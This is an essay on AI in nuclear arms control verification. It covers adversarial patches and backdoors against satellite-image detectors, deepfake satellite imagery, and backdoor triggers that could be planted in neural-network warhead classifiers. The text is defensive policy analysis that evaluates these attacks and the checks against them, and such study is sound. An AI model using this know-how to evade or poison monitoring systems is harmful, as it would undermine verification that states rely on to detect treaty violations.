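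Horowitz presents this as a prediction, not an established pattern. States may be more cautious, because armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China does not fit the theory neatly. If CSIS is right, China has good reason to doubt that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, yet in November 2024 President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. That agreement does not cover the software that interprets warnings, and outsiders cannot check whether China is keeping it.

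If Horowitz is right, better surveillance could leave the state conducting it less safe. Suppose one country's satellites and software make a rival fear for its launchers, and the rival responds by automating part of its warning system. The first country now has a somewhat better chance of destroying those launchers in a war it does not want, but also a greater risk that a false alarm will start one. It could lower that risk by limiting what it tracks or by promising not to use the information for an attack, but the rival would need a reason to believe the limits or the promise. The rival could also make its launchers harder to find on its own, though this may make them harder to count as well.

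## When a rival tries to fool the machine

The same nets, decoys and fresh paint that protect a launcher from attack can also hide one that breaks an agreement. *The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, 2026) treats arms control monitoring as a game between a hider and a seeker. AI helps the seeker, but it also gives the hider something new to deceive. A detector's error rate on ordinary images is a poor guide to how well it will perform against a hider, who will search for its mistakes and try to cause them.

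### Four kinds of attack

He, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, divides the threats into data poisoning, model evasion, data inference and model extraction.

Data poisoning corrupts the images or labels from which a model learns. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small mark to some training images and gives them a false label, so the model learns to link the two. The model still works normally on images without the mark. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested this on two standard sets of small pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The backdoor worked in 97% to 100% of cases, while accuracy on unmarked digits changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points. These pictures are far simpler than satellite images, but the result shows that a good score on ordinary tests does not rule out a backdoor.

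Model evasion changes a model's input without changing the model. A rival trying to hide something can alter the scene, for instance by putting a printed pattern on a vehicle, or alter the image file after the satellite has taken the picture. The same technique could in theory create decoys that overwhelm a monitoring system with false alarms.

Data inference means working out which images a model was trained on, which could reveal the sites a rival has been watching. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs, records the outputs and uses them to train a copy. If the copy is good, a state with something to hide could test its camouflage against it in private.

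Between states, evasion probably matters most, because a hider already controls its own bases and doesn't need access to the rival's computers. Extraction is difficult against a secret system that outsiders can't query, but much easier if the two sides share their software or an agency builds its detector on a public model. Vaynman's suggestion that rivals develop a monitoring tool together has a drawback, because the hider could practise fooling the tool. Inference mainly threatens intelligence secrets. Poisoning would normally require a spy or a hacker, unless the monitored state supplies the data itself.

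### When the monitored state supplies the baseline

Cooperative monitoring creates this exception. Suppose a state displays 60 bombers, each with a code painted on its wing, and its rival trains a detector on the images. Because every bomber appears with a code, the detector may learn to look for the code. It would then be most likely to miss a bomber without one, which is the bomber that would reveal a violation. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports such a shortcut in radar images, with a heat map showing that the background influenced a target-recognition model more than the target did.

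Every image in the bomber example is genuine and every label is true, so a search for tampering would find nothing. The state might not have intended to mislead anyone. A dishonest state could run extra lorries to a warhead store from the first day of the agreement, so that later deliveries of warheads looked routine.

To guard against this, the seeker needs images that the host did not choose, such as photographs taken before the agreement or during unannounced passes. The seeker can also erase the codes from some test images and check whether the detector still finds the bombers.

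### How well printed patterns work

Most experiments on evasion use an adversarial patch, a pattern that a program repeatedly adjusts to lower a detector's confidence. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patches to hide cars from YOLOv3, a widely used detector, assuming the attacker knew everything about the model. They tested the patches digitally by pasting them into aerial images, then printed them, placed them on or around three real cars, and filmed the cars from heights of about 40 and 60 metres.

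In the edited images, strips around a car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for a patch on the roof. On real cars, the roof patch generally worked better. From 40 metres, the detector's confidence was 20% to 34% of its normal level with a roof patch and 43% to 75% with strips. From 60 metres, it was 21% to 75% with a roof patch. Woo and Lee think the strips did worse because small errors in placement spoil their effect, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

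The real-world trials compared patched cars with bare ones, so some of the effect may have come from simply covering the roof. In the edited images, a random pattern on the roof reduced the detector's average precision, a score lowered by both missed and false detections, from 56% to 20%. The designed patch reduced it to 6%.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) compared each adversarial patch with an ordinary decal of the same size, to separate the effect of the patch's design from the effect of having any decal at all. In simulated images, the patches hid only 3% to 7% of vehicles from four detectors, and between half and nine-tenths of that effect came simply from having a decal. The patches did better against some models that outline vehicles pixel by pixel, but were much less effective from greater heights.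 Against one such model, their success rate fell from 69% at 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

The team also printed a decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles, from distances equivalent to the simulated heights. The decal did not fool the detector in any of 21 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as high as 13%, so the experiment doesn't rule out the 12% found in simulation. It is also weak evidence about full-sized vehicles outdoors.

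Satellites are much farther away, and a camera blurs any detail smaller than a pixel. In the simulation, a two-metre decal was about 36 pixels wide. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, it would be about seven pixels wide, and most of the pattern's detail would be lost. A 20-metre missile launcher has room for a larger pattern, but nobody seems to have published a test of such a pattern against a real satellite.

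The hider also has to choose a pattern before knowing the angle and light of the next image. When Shrestha and colleagues tailored patches to individual images, they succeeded in all 24 cases tried, but a single printable patch meant for every vehicle succeeded in only 42% of the same images. An intruder who could edit the image file could tailor the patch to that image. A state therefore has more reason to fear a break-in to its image archive than patterns painted on a rival's launchers.

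A roof or a net is also a simpler way to defeat an optical detector, and it requires no knowledge of the software. Special patterns might appeal most to a state that has promised not to conceal its weapons, because it could pass the patterns off as ordinary camouflage paint.

### Does a second sensor solve the problem?

Radar should make evasion harder, because paint that confuses a camera has little effect on a radar echo. *SRAW-Attack* also finds that changes to a radar image usually have to be stronger, and so more noticeable, than changes to a photograph. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) write in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* that earlier attacks on radar detectors ignored physical constraints. Their own method resembles electronic jamming, but they describe its physical use only as a possibility.

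The best evidence on deceiving several sensors comes from driverless cars. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which 3D-printed objects fooled both a camera and a laser scanner, and a 2024 study that attacked a camera, a laser scanner and a radar with a single object. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five systems against eight kinds of interference with the camera and three with the radar. Combining the sensors did not by itself make the systems robust, and moderate interference with only the camera caused severe errors.

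These systems worked at close range and merged their sensors' data into one answer. A satellite analyst can instead keep the photograph and the radar image separate and look again if they disagree. There seems to be no published case of a real object fooling both optical and radar satellites through a flaw in the software. Ordinary decoys might fool both without such a flaw, because a metal dummy launcher can look like a real one to a camera and to a radar.

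### Fabricated satellite images

A state can also invent an image outright, which now takes little skill. On 30 July 2026 Google added a tool to Google Earth that could add anything a user described to a satellite view of a real location. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) shows a fake Russian missile silo, which Matt Korda made with the tool, beside a real one. Google withdrew the tool the next day. The company pointed out that the images carried a watermark identifying them as AI-generated, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026), but Korda doubts that casual viewers would check for one.

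Fakes had already spread in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. The Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, posted "before" and "after" pictures of what it called an American radar in Qatar, and the post received more than 950,000 views. DW's *Fact check* (2026) matched the first picture, down to the position of every vehicle, to a 2025 Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain. The second was AI-generated. But Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, and genuine satellite images showed damage there, so exposing the fake did not rule out a real attack.

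Another fake, posted on 3 March, supposedly showed the ruins of a US missile early-warning radar in Qatar. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, found that it looked nothing like the real radar. The United States knows whether its radar is working, but an ally or another nuclear power might briefly believe that the United States had lost part of its warning system.

Some fakes are easy to expose. News reports of an attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, in January 2026 carried an image with AI-generated smoke and fires. SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* reports that the satellite company Vantor had photographed the airport on the same day and could show that the image was of a different airport. Establishing who is responsible can be harder. SpaceNews reports that the Chinese company MizarVision posted an artificially coloured copy of a Vantor image on X, but DW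 quotes the company as saying that all accounts using its name there are impostors.

Governments and companies can also remove things from real images. *Satellite Imagery, manipulation and account transparency* (Strick, 2026) describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that Yandex Maps had covered with copied squares of trees. Other providers' images showed the buildings. AI could make such edits much harder to notice. Korda expects that a government could use them to hide a new missile silo from independent researchers, though not from another country's military intelligence.

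An intelligence agency with its own satellites receives their data directly and can photograph a place again if it doubts an image. To deceive it with a fabricated image, a rival would probably have to break into the satellite, the ground station or the archive. The public and allies without satellites lack this protection. Leaders can ask their agencies, but in a crisis they may see the fake before analysts have checked it. Even if analysts expose it within two days, it may already have swayed a vote on an agreement or led a president to make a public threat.

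Fakes also weaken one of the main attractions of Morić and Korda's scheme, that governments could publish commercial images as evidence of a violation. The accused government could call the images fake. *The first AI war*, by the European fact-checking network EDMO, reports that people wrongly dismissed genuine photographs at the start of the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Most people are poor judges of such claims. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports that 165 people were right 54% of the time when asked to distinguish difficult AI images from real photographs. Satellite images are less familiar than the everyday subjects in that test. Independent checks may also be unavailable when they matter most. Several satellite companies restricted access to their images during the Iran war.

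### Which checks catch which deceptions

Proposed defences include access controls for data and models, more robust software, better system monitoring and plans for recovering from an attack. The table gives a rough judgement of how well five practical checks would perform.

| Check | Pattern that confuses software | Dummy weapon | Misleading baseline | Fabricated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different type of sensor | Usually catches it | Often, unless the dummy also imitates heat or radar echoes | Sometimes | Usually, if it observed the site at about the same time |
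| Independently trained model | Sometimes | Rarely | Often, if trained on other images | Sometimes |
| Provenance record | No | No | No | **Usually** |
| Human review | Usually, if someone opens the image | Sometimes | Sometimes, with older images for comparison | Unreliable by eye alone |
| Surprise timing | Only if the pattern is temporary | Sometimes, if crews are moving or assembling it | Sometimes | No |

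A provenance record shows where an image came from and whether anyone has changed it. The satellite operator's software calculates a short code from the image and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. The record can also include the time, the place and the satellite's name, so an analyst can check them against the satellite's known orbit. Glaser (2023), in *Deepfake Geospatial Information*, suggests marking authentic images where possible, because watermarks on synthetic ones do not address some of the main concerns about misinformation. But a signature cannot show that a launcher in the image is real, and a company under government pressure could sign an image it had already altered.

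A second model is only a partial safeguard, because patterns designed to fool one model can also fool another. When Shrestha and colleagues tested decals against one model, the best decal designed for it hid 15 percentage points more vehicles than a plain decal did, and one designed for a related model hid 6 points more. Developers can also train detectors to resist such patterns, but *ARMOR* (2026) describes defences for aerial imagery as understudied, and such training is difficult when images are scarce.

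Human review works well against patterns that confuse only software, because an analyst can still recognize a launcher with a strange decal. Agencies also need to give analysts a random sample of the images that raised no alarm, because the software won't flag images in which the pattern worked.

If a hider can't predict when images will be taken, it must maintain its deception constantly. A method that hides a launcher nine times out of ten has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of working every time on 30 independent occasions. In practice the occasions will not be fully independent, because the same paint may fool the same detector every time. And if the detector finds the launcher in only one of 30 images, an analyst might dismiss that detection as an error.

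### Accusing an honest state

The more a government worries about deception, the more likely it is to see it where there is none. Suppose a state declares ten launchers at a base, but its rival's software counts twelve because it misclassifies two fuel tankers under camouflage nets. To clear itself, the state may have to admit inspectors or reveal what else it keeps at the base. If it refuses, it looks guilty, as Iraq did. A third country, or opponents of the agreement at home, could deliberately create such a dispute with a decoy or a forged image.

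Old data can cause the same kind of error without any deception. This may have happened at the school in Minab. According to a Military Times investigation cited by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), old data in the Maven Smart System still classed the school as a military compound. In verification, an outdated record could lead software to treat a former missile plant as active and count every lorry leaving it as evidence of a violation.

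How much explanation a finding needs should depend on what a government intends to do with it. An alert with no explanation is enough to justify another photograph. A private question to the other side needs at least a place, a date and a description of what looks wrong. A formal charge could end an agreement, so it should rest on evidence that would persuade someone who didn't trust the software.

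Repeated detections alone may not be enough. In the earlier example of 400 monitored sites, only about one in nine alarms confirmed by an independent second check was real. If a third detector with the same error rates also confirmed an alarm, there would still be about an 8% chance that it was false, even if all three detectors were independent and nobody was trying to fool them.

The accuser should therefore be able to produce the original image with its provenance record and point to features that a human expert can recognise, such as the number of axles on a launcher. It should have evidence from a different kind of sensor and know how often the software makes mistakes at similar sites, including when someone is trying to fool the software. It needs to say which innocent explanations it considered, why it rejected them, and which rule the activity breaks. Governments may be reluctant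 to reveal some of this evidence, but they should at least demand it of their own analysts before making a charge.

A heat map of the pixels that influenced a model does not meet this standard. It can discredit a finding, for instance by showing that the model relied on the trees around a launcher, but a heat map centred on the vehicle does not prove that the vehicle is a launcher. A language model's written account of a detector's decision also falls short, because it may not describe how the detector reached its result.

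The accused state also needs to know what would disprove the charge. If the dispute is about two vehicles under nets, the accuser could agree in advance that lifting the nets during one satellite pass would settle it. An honest state could then clear itself without opening the whole base.

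## Measuring instruments that both sides can accept

Satellites cannot tell a real warhead from a dummy. An instrument next to the warhead could, because the uranium or plutonium inside gives off gamma rays and neutrons. Inspectors would need such an instrument if a treaty covered warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another. One obstacle is that both sides would have to trust the same instrument.

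### Why each side suspects the other's device

The radiation that identifies a warhead also reveals the amount and arrangement of its nuclear material, which every nuclear-armed state keeps secret. The host, the state that owns the warhead, therefore has to make sure that the instrument leaks no secrets. This process is called certification, and it applies the demonstrable control that Vaynman asks for to a single device. The inspector has to make sure that the instrument works as designed and shows genuine measurements, which is called authentication.

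The host will wonder whether an instrument supplied by the inspector contains a chip that stores the readings, and the inspector will wonder whether one supplied by the host has a hidden switch that produces a passing result whatever is in the container. Building the instrument together does not remove the suspicion, because it will probably stay at the host's site between inspections, where the host's engineers could open it. The inspector would most like to take the instrument apart after it has measured a secret object, but by then the host has good reason not to let it leave. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concluded that thirty years of research had not produced an instrument that satisfied both sides at once.

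### Instruments that answer only yes or no

Most of that research went into information barriers. A detector takes a full measurement, a computer analyses it inside a sealed case, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. The computer can select the light by checking attributes or by matching a template.

Attributes are properties that the two sides agree on in advance, such as the presence of plutonium above a minimum mass. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a system for checking them. The American prototype checked six attributes and needed five computers. The weakness of this approach is that the host knows exactly what will pass. If the minimum is 500 grams of plutonium, a host can present a 501-gram lump as a warhead and keep the real one.

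Template matching compares each item with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes how to obtain one. A joint team arrives unannounced at a missile base, picks a weapon at random and escorts it under seal to a laboratory. The weapon is probably genuine, because a state's deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles. But the template is itself a secret that someone has to store, and it works only for warheads of the same design.

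Matching a template does not require AI, or even a modern computer. Kütt and Glaser built a prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. It sorts gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the count for the inspected item in range i and Tᵢ is the count for the template. A small total means a match. A measurement takes two to three minutes. The processor has about 4,200 transistors, against billions in a modern one, and hobbyists have mapped its circuits completely. It is also hard to believe that anyone in the 1970s sabotaged it to defeat an arms control inspection decades later. The prototype has measured laboratory radiation sources but no warheads.

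The device designed by Kowitt and colleagues has no computer. It sends a pulse of neutrons through the object. Slower neutrons reach the detector later, so a neutron's arrival time reveals its energy. Uranium-235, the isotope that makes a uranium bomb possible, absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies. A circuit counts neutrons only in two short time windows, one in which uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one in which it does not, and a row of lights shows the totals. The host also places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, so the inspector can't work out the object's composition from the counts.

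The circuit has about 500 parts, each large enough to X-ray or test separately, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal. In a trial at a US national laboratory, the ratio between the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium, a gap of six times the statistical uncertainty. The fake was easy to catch because depleted uranium contains hardly any uranium-235 and both objects were simple plates. The team has not yet tested plutonium or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape.

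Simple parts can still be doctored before delivery. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply n identical units and that the host take apart all but two, then use those two interchangeably. If the inspector has doctored two units, the chance that both survive is 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten units. This somewhat understates the risk, because a single doctored unit among the ten would have a 20% chance of surviving. One leaking unit might be enough, so the host would want many more than ten.

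### Showing that two objects match without revealing either

Information barriers collect secret data and then keep it from the inspector. With a zero-knowledge protocol, the inspector becomes confident that a statement is true without learning anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*.

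Suppose a host has two bags of 37 marbles and wants to prove to an inspector that the bags hold equal numbers without revealing the 37. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a new large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. The inspector picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that each pair matches. The host then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, which already held, say, 612 marbles apiece. The inspector counts 649 in both. The bags must have held equal numbers, unless the host had rigged one pair and the inspector left that pair until last. A host who rigged one pair would have a one-in-ten chance of that happening. Since the inspector never knew about the 612, they can't infer anything about the 37 from the 649.

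The warhead test uses neutrons instead of marbles. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a test that used detectors filled with tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons pass through. The host privately exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand, so that each already contains as many bubbles as a genuine warhead would prevent by blocking neutrons. The table gives an invented example in which each detector would record 1,000 bubbles if nothing stood in the beam.

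| Detector | Bubbles added through a genuine warhead | Bubbles the host puts in beforehand | Total for a genuine warhead | Total for a fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Centre | 250 | 750 | 1,000 | **1,200** |
| Right | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. For a genuine warhead, each is about 1,000, give or take about 30 by chance, just as it would be with no warhead there. The fake lets too many neutrons through the centre, which raises the totals there. Those higher totals do reveal something about the design, so a host that cheats also risks its own secrets.

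A host could try to prepare detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns a set of detectors to the reference warhead and to each inspected item. Suppose there are ten items, nine of them fakes, and a mismatch goes unnoticed 10% of the time. The host escapes detection if the random assignment suits it (one chance in ten) or if the test misses the mismatch, which gives a 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% chance. Three independent rounds reduce that chance to 0.7%.

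Philippe and colleagues tried the method on steel and aluminium cubes under a hood. An arrangement identical to the reference gave a flat result, and three altered arrangements stood out clearly. A fourth, with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was marginal and would have needed more measurements. The experiment involved no nuclear material, and fast neutrons do not distinguish well between isotopes. To distinguish them better, Engel and Danagoulian used slower neutrons, with molybdenum and tungsten standing in for plutonium isotopes. A metal box passed as a cylinder when the beam hit it head-on, but not when they turned the box by 45 or 90 degrees, so an inspector would choose the angles at random.

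### The Chinese warhead-identification system

All these zero-knowledge methods need a reference warhead. In April 2025, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy proposed replacing it with a neural network. Their paper, *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, argues that using a reference warhead may leak secrets and that an inspector can never be certain it is genuine.

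The whole study is a computer simulation. A neutron source stands 30 centimetres from a warhead. Its neutrons are energetic enough to split uranium-235 but too weak to split much uranium-238, so the neutrons that come out indicate how much uranium-235 is present. They then pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes. The host has plugged 60% of the holes in a pattern that the inspector does not know. Bubble detectors behind the wall record the neutrons, and the resulting picture shows the warhead's round shape only if the wall is removed.

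Lyu and colleagues trained the network on simulated detector readings, each labeled 1 for enough weapons-usable uranium or 0 for too little. The warhead they describe is a simplified public model from 1990 with a 12-kilogram uranium core, 96.3% of it uranium-235. In one fake they cut that share to 49%, and in another they removed 4 kilograms of the uranium. They also tested other warhead designs and loose pieces of uranium, but withheld the details as unpublishable. They report that the network classified the cases correctly, but do not give the number of examples or an accuracy or error rate.

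GlobalSpec's news report *China develops world's first nuclear warhead detector to identify decoys* mentions millions of simulations and says the training required details of real warheads, but neither claim appears in the original paper. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) says the team has completed only the first step.

The fakes in the paper lacked between a third and a half of their uranium-235, so the results do not show whether the network would detect a missing half-kilogram. The method as described also covers only uranium, although many warheads contain plutonium.

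A more basic problem is that loose uranium of the right mass and purity passes as a true warhead. The system checks for material, as the old attribute systems did, so a host could hand over uranium from its stockpile and keep the warhead. Lyu and colleagues count the uranium's passing as a success, because it suggests that the answer does not depend on the secret design.

The claim to zero knowledge is also weaker than it sounds. Lyu and colleagues illustrate it with a cave puzzle in which a cheat has one chance in 65,536 of surviving 16 rounds, but they don't calculate the equivalent for a warhead. The inspector can see the neutron counts because he or she feeds them into the program. Every wall blocks about the same share of neutrons, so the total count rises with the amount of uranium-235, which a host wants to hide. Repeated tests could reveal more, because averaging the readings from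 many different walls would tend to cancel out the random patterns, and the warhead's shape could begin to reappear. With Philippe and colleagues' method, an honest host's readings stay flat however many times the inspector repeats the test.

### What a trained network adds to the problem

Someone who has a network's weights, the numbers set during training, can sometimes recover information about the training examples. Turturica and Iancu (2023), in *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, acknowledge this risk in their own design, in which a network compares encrypted measurements of a template and an inspected item without decrypting them. The independent overseer who owns the network could extract information about its training data. If that data came from real warheads, the weights would be secret too, so the host would refuse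 to let the inspector examine them and the inspector could not authenticate the instrument.

A network's errors are also hard to explain, because it gives a score without a reason. When the Apple IIe rejects an item, the host's own experts can see which energy range differed. In simulated tests, Turturica and Iancu's encrypted version accepted no fakes but rejected 22.5% of genuine warheads. At that rate, a state that honestly presented 100 warheads would have about 22 of them rejected. Turturica and Iancu reply that a rejection would lead to a more thorough search, but the host wanted to avoid such a search.

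A backdoor of the kind data poisoning can plant may be the hardest problem. In the Chinese design, the host chooses which holes in the wall to plug, so a dishonest host could use one particular pattern as the trigger. If it had secretly trained the network to output "genuine" whenever the measurements showed the effect of that pattern, ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the backdoor, since there are more than 10¹¹⁵ ways to plug 60% of 400 holes. Taking units apart at random would not help either, because every copy of the network has the same weights.

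Inspectors who have a reference warhead have little reason to accept these risks, since they can make the comparison with a short sum or a ratio of two counts. A network is more useful where no simple test exists, such as for finding launchers in satellite images or lorries in footage from a camera outside a warhead store. Commercial images of bases are also far less sensitive than measurements of a warhead, so rivals could more easily share them for training.

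### Building a model together

Lyu and colleagues propose that the two sides simulate the data, train the network and seal the program together, working from the host's declaration of its nuclear material. Joint work would make tampering harder, but realistic simulations could reveal information about the warhead to the inspector, while less detailed ones might produce a network that fails on a real warhead.

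*Algorithmically Secure Classification of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material for Treaty Verification* (Komkov, Hecht and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that researchers at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, trained only on data that contain no secrets. They used a published method to generate 72,857 simulated gamma-ray measurements of nuclear materials behind various kinds of shielding. Because the training data included no warhead designs, nobody can extract one from the classifier's weights. To protect the measurement itself, the program adds each gamma ray's contribution to a small set of running totals as the ray arrives, then discards the original reading, so it never stores a full spectrum.

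This protection reduced accuracy only slightly. The system distinguished weapons-grade from other material 86% of the time, compared with 89% without the running totals. By the end of the project, Padilla, Siefert and colleagues reported more than 90% accuracy in *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*. The error rate is still too high for a treaty to rely on a single reading, and the 2023 simulations left out the random noise of real measurements. Human analysts could not identify the material from spectra that the team reconstructed from the totals, but the team had not yet proved that no one could. A rival with a list of likely warhead designs might not need to reconstruct the spectra, because it could calculate the totals for each design and see which fitted best.

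Open code would help both sides check the parts of the system that people can read. The United Kingdom and Norway published the software and circuit plans for an information barrier they developed together from 2007. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents an open-source system for exchanging information about warhead inventories. The system uses hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. It combines an American and a Russian hash standard, so neither government has to rely on the other's cryptography alone.

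Publishing a network's weights does not make them readable in the same way. The two sides could instead agree on the data and the training program, run the training separately, and check that they get identical weights. This would expose any later change to the weights but not a trigger planted in the shared data, so each side would also need a say in how a computer randomly selects the training examples.

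Governments have rehearsed some of the simpler safeguards. In April 2022 experts from 11 countries met at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, to simulate the dismantlement of a warhead belonging to a fictional state, Ipindovia. The *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes how one team played the hosts and another the inspectors. The hosts handled the equipment while the inspectors watched, and tags identified devices that both sides had checked. Whenever photographs or video left the restricted area, the teams compared hashes to make sure nobody had changed the files.

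The exercise included an information barrier from Sandia that uses template matching. Inspectors used it to confirm that an item was the same one they had measured earlier, not that it was a warhead. The item was a radioactive substitute that roughly imitated 50 grams of plutonium, so the exercise could not show whether a nuclear-armed state would allow the device near a real weapon. This was the second such exercise, after one in 2019. Both were part of a partnership of 25 countries led by the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*.

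None of the technologies tested in 2022 was a trained neural network. In a future exercise, the host and inspector teams could train one together. The hosts would have secret orders to plant a trigger in it, and the inspectors would try to find the trigger before the first measurement.

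## Who holds the intelligence and who may see it

Most intelligence about nuclear forces is available to only one side. The government that collects it analyses it in secret and decides whom to tell, so its rival often has to judge a claim without seeing the evidence. In an inspection, by contrast, the host and the inspector can see the same result from an instrument they have both checked. The table compares four arrangements for who holds intelligence and who may see it.

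| Arrangement | Example | Who can check whom |
|---|---|---|
| Each side relies on its own systems | The United States and the Soviet Union under SALT | Each can check the other's forces, but not the evidence behind the other's accusations |
| One side sees far more | The United States and North Korea | The stronger side can check the weaker one, which has to take most claims on trust |
| A third party shares its findings | US flights over the Sinai in the 1970s | Both sides can check each other, if they trust the third party |
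| All parties receive the same data | The monitoring network of the nuclear test ban | Every party can check every other, and can check the analysis too |

Few rivals fit one row exactly. The United States and the Soviet Union could both count each other's silos, for example, but the United States was much better at tracking the other side's missile submarines.

### How unequal intelligence hurts both sides

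Suppose two states agree to keep no more than 100 launchers each, but only one has good satellites and the software to analyze their images. The weaker state can't confirm that its rival has stopped at 100, so it may keep a few extra launchers as insurance. It also can't properly answer an accusation. If the rival claims to have counted 104 launchers, the weaker state may know that it owns only 100, but it can't show that four of the objects counted are fuel tankers, because it has never seen the images. It also doesn't know what else the rival can see, so the cautious assumption is that the rival is tracking its launchers. That gives the weaker state a reason to hide them, which would make it look guilty.

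The stronger state has a different problem, because other governments will want proof of a violation, and that proof may reveal how sharp its satellites are or which radio link it has tapped. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) argues that states often want to expose a violation but hold back for fear of revealing the sources and methods that uncovered it.

A rough calculation shows how much less persuasive an accusation is when the accuser withholds its evidence. Suppose outside governments think there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating. They expect its rival to accuse it 90% of the time if it is cheating and 30% of the time if it isn't, whether by mistake or for political advantage. By Bayes' rule, an accusation without evidence raises their estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. If the rival shows evidence that 90% of cheating states but only 2% of honest ones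 would face, the estimate rises to 83%.

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty followed this pattern. In 2014 the United States first publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, but it did not publicly name the missile until 2017. In late 2018 the US director of national intelligence finally explained how Russia had disguised the tests, and NATO's members jointly endorsed the charge days later. Russia denied the charge throughout and complained that it had seen no proof.

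Showing evidence doesn't settle a dispute if nobody else can check how analysts interpreted it. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council satellite photographs of Iraqi sites as evidence of chemical weapons. The photographs were real, but the sites held no such weapons, and most members of the Council had no images of their own to compare with them.

Carnegie and Carson propose giving the intelligence to an international body that can act on it without passing it on. They studied intelligence that governments gave to the International Atomic Energy Agency and found that better protection for secrets at the agency led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. They also warn that this arrangement gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, concludes that sharing intelligence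 is critical to effective verification but carries risks for both the intelligence services and the body that receives it.

This helps the accuser much more than the accused. In 2008 the agency reported that it had received documents about alleged Iranian weapons work but did not have permission to give Iran copies of many of them. Iran called the documents forgeries. Whether or not they were, an innocent state would also have had difficulty rebutting papers it could not examine.

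A government may also stay silent about a violation to protect the agreement. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken an agreement by showing how common cheating is and making it look more threatening to other states. AI could make this problem more frequent. If software finds dozens of minor breaches a year, a government that announces each one may persuade the public that the agreement is worthless.

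### Does AI widen the gap?

AI has made images cheaper to analyse, which helps weaker states. Köksal and Alatan's small model, trained on about a hundred pictures of missile sites, outperformed a far larger commercial one. A state with a few good engineers could do the same. Weaker states can also turn to commercial companies. *Eyes Wide Open*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that new American remote-sensing companies were appearing about ten times as fast around 2015 as a decade earlier, and that the market for analysing the data had also grown.

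Buying the images costs far more than analyzing them with AI. Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single high-resolution image, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article. At $300 each, daily images of 400 sites would cost about $44 million a year. If running a model cost ten cents an image, analyzing them all would add less than $15,000. Large customers presumably pay less per image, but the software would still be a tiny fraction of the total cost.

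A state that owns satellites avoids this bill and can decide where they point. It also has intercepted messages, radar data and decades of labelled pictures, so it gains more from software that combines sources. AI therefore narrows the gap between stronger and weaker states in tasks that need only ordinary photographs, such as counting silos or bombers. It probably widens the gap in tracking mobile launchers, which needs frequent satellite passes, several kinds of sensor and a lot of computing. This is unfortunate, because the weaker state becomes better at verifying an agreement while the stronger one becomes better at finding targets.

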